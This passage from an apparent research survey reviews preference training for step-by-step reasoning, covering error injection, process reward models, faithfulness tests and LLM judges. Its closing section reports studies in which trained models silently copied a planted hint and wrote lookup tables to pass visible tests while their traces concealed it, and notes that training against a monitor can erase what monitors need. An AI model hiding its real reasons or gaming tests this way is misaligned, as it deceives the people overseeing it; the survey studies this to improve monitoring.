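The comparison cannot show that removing the reference model helped, because CPO also adds a likelihood term. Testing DPO with a likelihood term would separate the two changes, and *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* had already used that combination successfully in mathematics. A control with further SFT would also be useful, because with β at 0.1, the value used in the DPO runs, the likelihood term pushes up the chosen trace's probability at least ten times as strongly as the preference term does.

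The size of CPO's advantage is uncertain too. Qwen3-14B scored 28.2% on MMQA after CPO on half of the pairs, 31.5% on three-quarters and 50.0% on all of them. SFT on correct traces had already reached 32.0%. The 18.5-point jump from adding the last 480 pairs is hard to explain by the amount of data, and repeated runs would show whether it is stable. Singh and colleagues also report gains on questions that involve three tables, but the scores on one of the two tests are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests that the test had only 16 questions.

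The results of their check on the answer judge contradict each other. They report 70.4% precision on accepted answers, which would mean that 8 of 27 accepted answers were wrong, but they also report eight wrongly rejected answers and only one wrongly accepted. The second account is more plausible because another model rated 92% of the chosen traces as correct or nearly so. The 70.4% may be recall mislabelled as precision.

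The pairs also have the style problem described earlier, because GPT-4o wrote every chosen trace and Gemini wrote every rejected one. Singh and colleagues found that using two different models gave better results than using one, and they recommend it because it makes the traces easier to tell apart. An easier distinction is not necessarily more useful, though CPO did improve the answers as well.

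### Retrieval: the same steps, three kinds of training

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) studies models that search Wikipedia while answering a question. They count a step as sound if it follows logically and the retrieved passages support it. In one example, an earlier system answers a question about Vernon Sewell using a passage about John Sewell. If both men had been born in the same city, checking the final answer to a question about birthplace would not reveal this mistake. A model can also recover from a bad query by writing a better one, so *PRO-Step* labels every step instead of stopping at the first error.

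QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, labelled about 110,000 steps as good or bad, and an 8-billion-parameter process reward model then learned to predict those labels. To make pairs, the model being trained samples up to three next steps from each point in a search tree. Each step's value is the average quality of the answers it leads to, plus 0.3 if the reward model rates the step as good. Two steps with the same prefix form a pair, and the one with the higher value is the chosen step, so all the rejected steps are sampled negatives.

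The next table gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average scores over five sets of questions. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference, and F1 here measures the word overlap between each answer and its reference.

| Training | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen steps | 30.2 | 39.1 |
| KTO on chosen and rejected steps | 28.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO on pairs | 34.5 | 44.1 |
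| DPO on pairs ranked by answers alone | 32.7 | 41.9 |

DPO and SFT used the same chosen steps and learning rate, so DPO's 4.3-point lead in exact match is good evidence that the rejected steps helped. KTO's last place is less informative because its learning rate was a quarter of theirs.

The case for process labels is weaker. Compared with using answers alone, adding the reward model's verdict with a weight of 0.3 raised exact match by 1.8 points. A weight of 0.5 reduced exact match to 31.4%, below the answers-only version, and a weight of 1 gave 33.4%. The average over the three weights is 33.1%, 0.4 points above the answers-only version. The researchers also kept only pairs whose answers differed clearly in quality, which left few pairs with equally good answers, where process labels would add the most.

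Process labels seem to have had more effect on the steps. With the reward model, 26.8% of correct answers had a flawed intermediate step, compared with 40.3% without it. But QwQ-32B also judged these steps, by the same rules as before, so part of the improvement may be that the model learned to produce steps that QwQ-32B rates as correct.

Grading these steps is also harder than grading arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.7 regraded about 500 of them, and its grades matched QwQ-32B's on 91% of final answers, 77% of searches and 56% of steps that contained only reasoning, which is barely better than chance.

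A failed experiment by Kim, Lee and Kim gives unusually direct evidence about style. For 1,456 questions that the model had got wrong, they put the reward model's criticism into the prompt and had the original model continue from the last sound step. They then added pairs containing these continuations to the training data. The DPO loss fell from 0.42 to 0.22 and the average margin grew from 2.17 to 3.48, but this meant only that the pairs were easier to tell apart. Exact match dropped from 34.5% to 23.8%. They attributed the drop to the new chosen steps commenting at length on the criticism, which is absent when the model answers real questions.

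### Typed errors in medicine

*MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical test for process reward models, includes 14 types of clinical error, such as replacing a medical fact or reversing cause and effect. It weights each type by its possible harm to a patient. Ordinary DPO has no such weighting, so it would treat harmless and dangerous errors alike.

In *Mind the Rarities*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used injected errors to train a model to diagnose rare skin diseases. To make the chosen traces, a language model turned published case reports into five stages of reasoning, from the patient's symptoms to the mechanism of the disease. Some rejected traces reached a wrong diagnosis through a cognitive bias, while others kept the right diagnosis but contained three or four logical errors. Each of the 5,154 training cases had two pairs, for a total of 10,308.

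SFT on the correct traces raised diagnostic accuracy in three models by 53% to 152% relative to its starting value. DPO then added less than 0.6%, which is at most about five of the 771 test cases. The pairs with a wrong diagnosis should have been able to improve this score, so the models seem to have learned little from them. The pairs with the right diagnosis train the models to reason better towards the same answer. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of DPO only on the diagnoses that the models reached or considered, so they could have missed a gain in reasoning.

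The chosen traces were not always sound either. A dermatologist reviewed 50 cases and approved the reasoning in 90% of them. At 30 to 45 minutes per case, checking all the training cases would take between 2,600 and 3,900 hours. Error injection could save some of this time, since a doctor would still have to approve each original trace but could then check the altered version by reading only the changed step and its context.

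## Tests of the trained model's steps: faithfulness, admitted errors and recovery

Most studies of preference training, like the trial on rare skin diseases, report only scores for final answers. A higher score does not show whether the answer depends on the written steps, or what the model does after a false step. A few studies have tested this directly, but most of them did not use injected errors in the training pairs.

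### Whether the steps drive the answer

A trace is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, whether or not the steps are valid. If a model writes "96 − 15 = 72" and answers 8 because of that line, its trace is faithful but invalid. If it instead memorised the answer 9 in training and writes a correct derivation for it, the trace is valid but unfaithful.

Steps can also help a model without being valid. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the first 30% of the sentences in the training traces, and the model still correctly answered 75% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model trained without traces. A model trained on traces from unrelated problems correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar length, compared with 88% for the model trained without traces, so the unrelated traces did not help.

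To test faithfulness, researchers change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, use four such tests:

- **Early answering:** cut the trace off before it reaches the answer.
- **Added mistake:** put an error into one step and let the model write the rest.
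- **Filler:** replace the trace with meaningless symbols such as dots.
- **Paraphrase:** reword the first part and let the model continue.

The score is *p* − *p*′, where *p* is the probability of the original answer with the full trace and *p*′ is its probability after the change. If a model gives "9" a probability of 0.95 after the full pencil trace and 0.30 when the trace stops at "12 × 8 = 96", the early-answering score is 0.65. A high score is better on the first three tests, but the ideal score on the paraphrase test is zero because rewording should not affect the answer.

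These tests measure contextual faithfulness. Parametric faithfulness is whether the model's answer depends on the knowledge in its parameters that each step expresses. To measure it, researchers train the model to forget the knowledge in one step, check whether its answer changes, and repeat this for every step. The score is the share of steps for which the answer changes. The method suits factual questions better than arithmetic, since forgetting a number or a minus sign would also damage unrelated calculations.

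The added-mistake test penalises a model for correcting mistakes. If the model corrects the inserted "96 − 15 = 72" and still answers 9, the trace counts as unfaithful because the answer has not changed. A low score can therefore mean either that the model's answers don't depend on its steps or that the model corrects mistakes in them.

### DPO on faithfulness scores

Sun and colleagues also used these scores to build DPO pairs. They sampled several traces for each question, scored them with one test, and used the highest-scoring trace as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The labels therefore reflect influence on the answer rather than validity. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and on LogiQA. The table gives the scores of Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA.

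| Test used to build the DPO pairs | Early answering | Added mistake | Filler | Paraphrase (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Added mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrase | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on a test gave the best score on that test in only two of the four columns. Training on added mistakes moved the paraphrase score further from zero, as it did in 8 of 12 comparisons across models, datasets and training methods. A model that learns to react to changes in its trace may also react to harmless rewording.

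Training on parametric scores improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training on contextual scores improved parametric scores in 40 of 48, a slightly lower rate. Most of the gains were small. Averaged over all tests, DPO raised scores by 0.020 and SFT on the chosen traces raised them by 0.013, so the rejected traces probably helped a little.

Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points after DPO and 7.8 after SFT, while accuracy on LogiQA hardly changed. SFT improved accuracy more than DPO did but improved faithfulness less, so greater faithfulness is unlikely to be the main reason for the better answers.

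Sun and colleagues mention an earlier method, FRODO, that is closer to error injection because it trains a model to prefer correct reasoning chains to counterfactual ones. Training on such pairs might make a model's own steps more accurate without making them more influential, and only an intervention on the trained model's traces can test their influence.

### Faithfulness to evidence, and its cost in accuracy

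For questions about supplied documents, "faithful" often also means that the documents support the steps and the steps support the answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* and state explicitly that they do not claim their traces reveal the model's internal computation.

The CRAFT method trains Qwen2.5 models with GRPO rather than DPO. The model writes a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and an answer. It earns rewards for the right format, documents and answer. A larger language model judges the trace and adds a reward based on four checks, including whether the cited documents support the claims. For the 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions, the table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, followed by the percentage of traces that the judge found consistent overall.

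| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 58.5 | 56.5 / 83.3 | 57.9 / 76.9 |
| SFT | 31.0 / 51.2 | 57.8 / 83.4 | 62.7 / 79.0 |
| GRPO without the judge's reward | 51.5 / 82.0 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 94.7 |
| GRPO with the judge's reward | 53.1 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

Accuracy and faithfulness rose together, so there was no trade-off at this size. Most of the improvement in faithfulness came without a reward for it. The judge's reward added only 1.5 to 2.1 points to faithfulness and 1.6 to 1.8 to accuracy. The same judge graded the final traces, so part of these small gains may reflect the judge's preferences.

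The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did lose accuracy, falling from 6.0% to 1.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The four-part format was apparently too demanding for it. Requiring a model to write auditable steps can therefore reduce its accuracy when it struggles to produce the format at all.

### Better at solving, worse at admitting errors

Avoiding mistakes and recognising them are different skills. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) used DPO on GSM8K problems to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each skill separately. For solving, they used ordinary answer-labelled preference pairs. For checking, they gave the model a problem and a proposed answer, and the chosen response gave the correct verdict, PASS or FAIL.

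Each trained model then solved test problems and checked its own answers. It had only the answer during the check, without the trace, so the test measures whether a model admits a wrong result but not whether it can find the faulty step. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and sample sizes.

| | Untrained | DPO on solving | DPO on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 83.1% of 350 | 86.6% of 350 | 83.6% of 250 |
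| Wrong answers marked FAIL | 67.8% (40 of 59) | 44.7% (21 of 47) | 46.3% (19 of 41) |
| Right answers marked FAIL | 13.4% (39 of 291) | 10.2% (31 of 303) | 4.3% (9 of 209) |

Both kinds of training made the model admit fewer of its errors. The errors that remained after DPO on solving may have been harder to recognise, but this probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Even if the untrained model had caught all 12 of the errors that disappeared, it would still have caught 28 of the other 47, or 60%. But the samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 5 to 42 points, and the gain of 12 right answers could be chance.

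Nikazad and Ramanujan conclude that DPO on checking produces a better-calibrated verifier, because it seldom rejects a right answer. But it also accepts more wrong answers, so it may only have become more lenient. The index *d*′ can separate these possibilities because it measures how well a checker distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how lenient it is. Guessing gives a *d*′ of zero. Calculated from the counts above, *d*′ is about 1.6 for the untrained model, 1.1 after DPO on solving and 1.6 after DPO on checking. Training on checking thus seems to have made the model more lenient without improving its judgement, while training on solving seems to have made its judgement worse.

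The mix of training pairs could have caused the leniency. If most of the proposed answers were right, most of the chosen verdicts were PASS, and the model could lower its loss by choosing PASS more often. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers would test this. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest instead that preference training makes a model more confident in general, which would also explain the drop after DPO on solving.

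They also argue for using real errors over synthetic ones, because synthetic negatives such as generic error messages may not resemble the ways a model really fails. They sampled up to five solutions per problem to find both a right and a wrong one, and gave pairs with a real error 1.2 times the usual weight. They did not train a model on synthetic errors for comparison. Their argument is also much stronger against generic error messages than against a complete solution with one altered step and a coherent continuation.

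### After a mistake

Pairs built on correct prefixes teach a model little about recovering from errors. When the prompt ends with "12 × 8 = 96", DPO makes "96 − 15 = 72" less probable as the next step, but the loss has no term for what the model should write after that error. Adding a coherent continuation to the rejected trace doesn't show the model a better way to continue either.

Such training can still make mistakes rarer. If a model errs on 5% of steps, about 34% of its eight-step solutions contain at least one mistake. Halving the error rate reduces this to 18%. In those solutions, however, the model has to continue from a prefix that contains a mistake, and its training data included no good continuations of such prefixes.

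*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that mistakes in the context usually make reasoning models less accurate, even when the models are told to check for them. The study gave 11 models problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each problem came with a wrong solution, which the model was told to verify before solving the problem afresh. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. On ten problems from the AIME 2024 exam, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% and Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 41.3%, while GPT-5 lost less than a point and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. On another competition, GPT-5 fell from 91.1% to 84.8%.

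The new attempts also resembled the old ones. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24, so a program can compare the tree structures of two attempts. After reading a wrong attempt, models wrote expressions closer in structure to it than the ones they wrote from scratch.

Accuracy still dropped on most tests when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. Some models recovered when they had correctly rejected the solution themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B did not.

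Cheng and colleagues then used SFT to teach GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error. With a wrong solution in the prompt, its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached without one. The gain on AIME 2025 was only about two points, and the model became worse at using correct solutions. These experiments put a whole failed attempt in the prompt, which may influence the model more than a single false step in its own trace.

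### Pairs that begin with the mistake

Self-Fix Step-DPO, the method in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, puts the false step into the prompt. In the pencil problem, the prompt would end with "96 − 15 = 72". The chosen response would be a phrase that signals an error, followed by "96 − 15 = 81", and the rejected response would be "72 / 9 = 8". If *s*<sub>k</sub><sup>−</sup> is the false step, *c* the correction and *s*<sub>k+1</sub><sup>−</sup> the uncorrected next step, the margin is

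$$M = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c \mid x, s_{<k}, s_k^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x, s_{<k}, s_k^-)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_{k+1}^- \mid x, s_{<k}, s_k^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{k+1}^- \mid x, s_{<k}, s_k^-)}.$$

Because the false step is now part of the prompt, DPO neither rewards nor penalises it directly. The model therefore trains in two stages, first on the original Step-DPO pairs to learn to avoid the mistake, then on 8,416 new pairs to learn to correct it. A second version adds GPT-4o's explanation of the error before the correction. The reflection pairs for computer use follow a similar plan.

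The researchers trained seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in accuracy relative to the starting models, in percentage points.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Self-Fix Step-DPO | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Self-Fix Step-DPO with explanations | +1.4 | +0.9 |

The second stage added about half a point at most, and it also involved more training. Without the first stage, it lowered one Qwen2 model's MATH score from 53.9% to 53.1%, while the two stages together raised it to 55.6%.

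In a published example, the trained model corrects an error on its second attempt. The task is to find what percentage of each eight-hour day a custodian needs to clean 80 classrooms in five days, at 15 minutes each. The model calculates 250%, wrongly identifies the multiplication by 100 as the mistake, and gets 250% again. It then finds that it has counted only one of the five days, and reaches the right answer, 50%. The impossible percentage prompted the correction, and a wrong but plausible answer would not provide that warning.

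Recovery remains limited. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the version with explanations flagged only 35.9% of false steps. Two methods based mainly on SFT flagged 49.9% and 54.6% but had lower accuracy. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* concludes that detecting more errors does not by itself improve answers, probably because frequent correction also disturbs sound steps. The comparison omits the untrained model and Step-DPO alone, so it cannot show how much the second stage improved detection.

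Injected errors could supply many more pairs of this kind. An editor already has the correct step, the false one and, if a program recomputes the rest, the uncorrected continuation. But a model trained on these pairs may learn to correct only the editor's mistakes, as happened when Wu and colleagues trained models on injected errors with SFT. A fair test would therefore start from false steps that the trained model wrote itself.

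### Whether judges can check the steps

Many tests of a trained model's steps use a language model as judge, including the GPT-4o error counts for RISE. The CoT-Pass@k score counts a right answer only if a judge also approves the reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) used error injection to test the judges.

The test used 720 solutions with correct answers, written by two Qwen3.5 models for competition and school problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made four altered copies of each solution. The first had a slightly wrong number in the middle, the second lacked the last quarter of the reasoning, and the third had only the final answer wrong. In the fourth, the final answer's value was replaced with the same wrong number wherever it appeared. The table gives the percentage of solutions that each judge accepted.

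| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | R1-distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One wrong number in the middle | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Wrong final answer only | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Wrong final answer throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

A wrong number in the reasoning made no measurable difference to any judge, and deleting the last quarter of the reasoning led to a drop of only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges mostly rejected solutions whose final answer was wrong. They accepted more of these solutions when the reasoning contained the same wrong value, even though those solutions had more errors. Their verdicts seem to depend heavily on whether the reasoning and the answer agree.

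The altered number in the middle resembles the hidden error in the pencil problem, which process labels are meant to catch. However, the judges may have had reason to overlook it, because Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used the number, and in a long trace it could belong to an abandoned attempt. That doesn't explain why two judges preferred the more thoroughly corrupted wrong answers.

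A judge can also miss errors even when it usually agrees with people. Two annotators checked 500 traces from CRAFT, and the judge agreed with them 93% of the time on average. But most traces were sound, and the judge passed 25 (23%) of the 108 in which the annotators found claims that the documents didn't support. Researchers who grade steps with a judge should therefore report the share of known errors it catches for each type, as well as its overall agreement.

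### Sound-looking traces and oversight

People and monitoring programs also read traces to find out what a model is doing. For this purpose a trace needs to reveal what influenced the answer, even if the influence was a bad reason. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three requirements, where *P* is the prompt, *C* the trace and *A* the answer:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace largely determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
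- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

If the pencil problem came with a note saying that a teacher guessed 9, a model could copy the guess and write a derivation that reaches it. Every step would be valid and the trace would be sufficient, but the trace would not show that the note influenced the answer.

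Training on outcomes alone can produce models whose traces omit what influenced their answers. Jia and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems that included a guess from "a Stanford professor". The guess was right 75% of the time. The model increasingly followed it but seldom mentioned it. In a second experiment, models repaired faulty programs and were rewarded for passing visible tests. They learned to write lookup tables of the expected outputs, and their traces almost never revealed this.

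The researchers then changed how the model learned without adding any reward for the trace. In the most successful version, only the tokens in the trace contributed directly to parameter updates. The models still used lookup tables, but this was visible in their traces far more often. The same change helped when a model trained on ordinary mathematics was later given wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a conventionally trained model, but when it did, about 90% of its traces reflected the hint.

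Rewarding the trace directly is riskier. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), training for short traces or against a monitor can remove the information a monitor needs. Its remedy is to reward traces for how much they reveal about the output beyond what the prompt reveals, with most weight on the least informative traces. This substantially restored monitoring in models where earlier training had degraded it.

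Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues ask the general question in the title of a 2026 paper, *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict: When can we safely optimize chain-of-thought?* All three relations seem possible for pairs based on validity. If a model really solves the pencil problem through its steps, learning to write "96 − 15 = 81" improves both the trace and the answer, so the aims are aligned. If the pairs mainly teach tidier wording, they may not change how informative the trace is.

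Training for valid steps can conflict with training for faithful ones when the model uses a shortcut. "The teacher guessed 9, so the answer is 9" is an invalid derivation but an honest account of how the model got its answer. If pairs were labelled by validity, this trace would be rejected in favour of a clean calculation. DPO would then discourage the admission without necessarily stopping the model from copying the guess. Pairs made only by altering arithmetic steps contain no such admissions, so they carry less of this risk than pairs that penalise every unsupported conclusion.

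A hint test would measure the damage. Researchers would train one copy of a model with DPO on pairs with injected errors and another with SFT on the same correct traces, then give both copies problems with wrong hints. If the DPO model followed the hints as often as the SFT model but mentioned them less, its steps would have become more polished and less informative. The researchers could get a second measurement by altering a step in each model's own traces, if they counted explicit corrections separately from answers that ignored the change.
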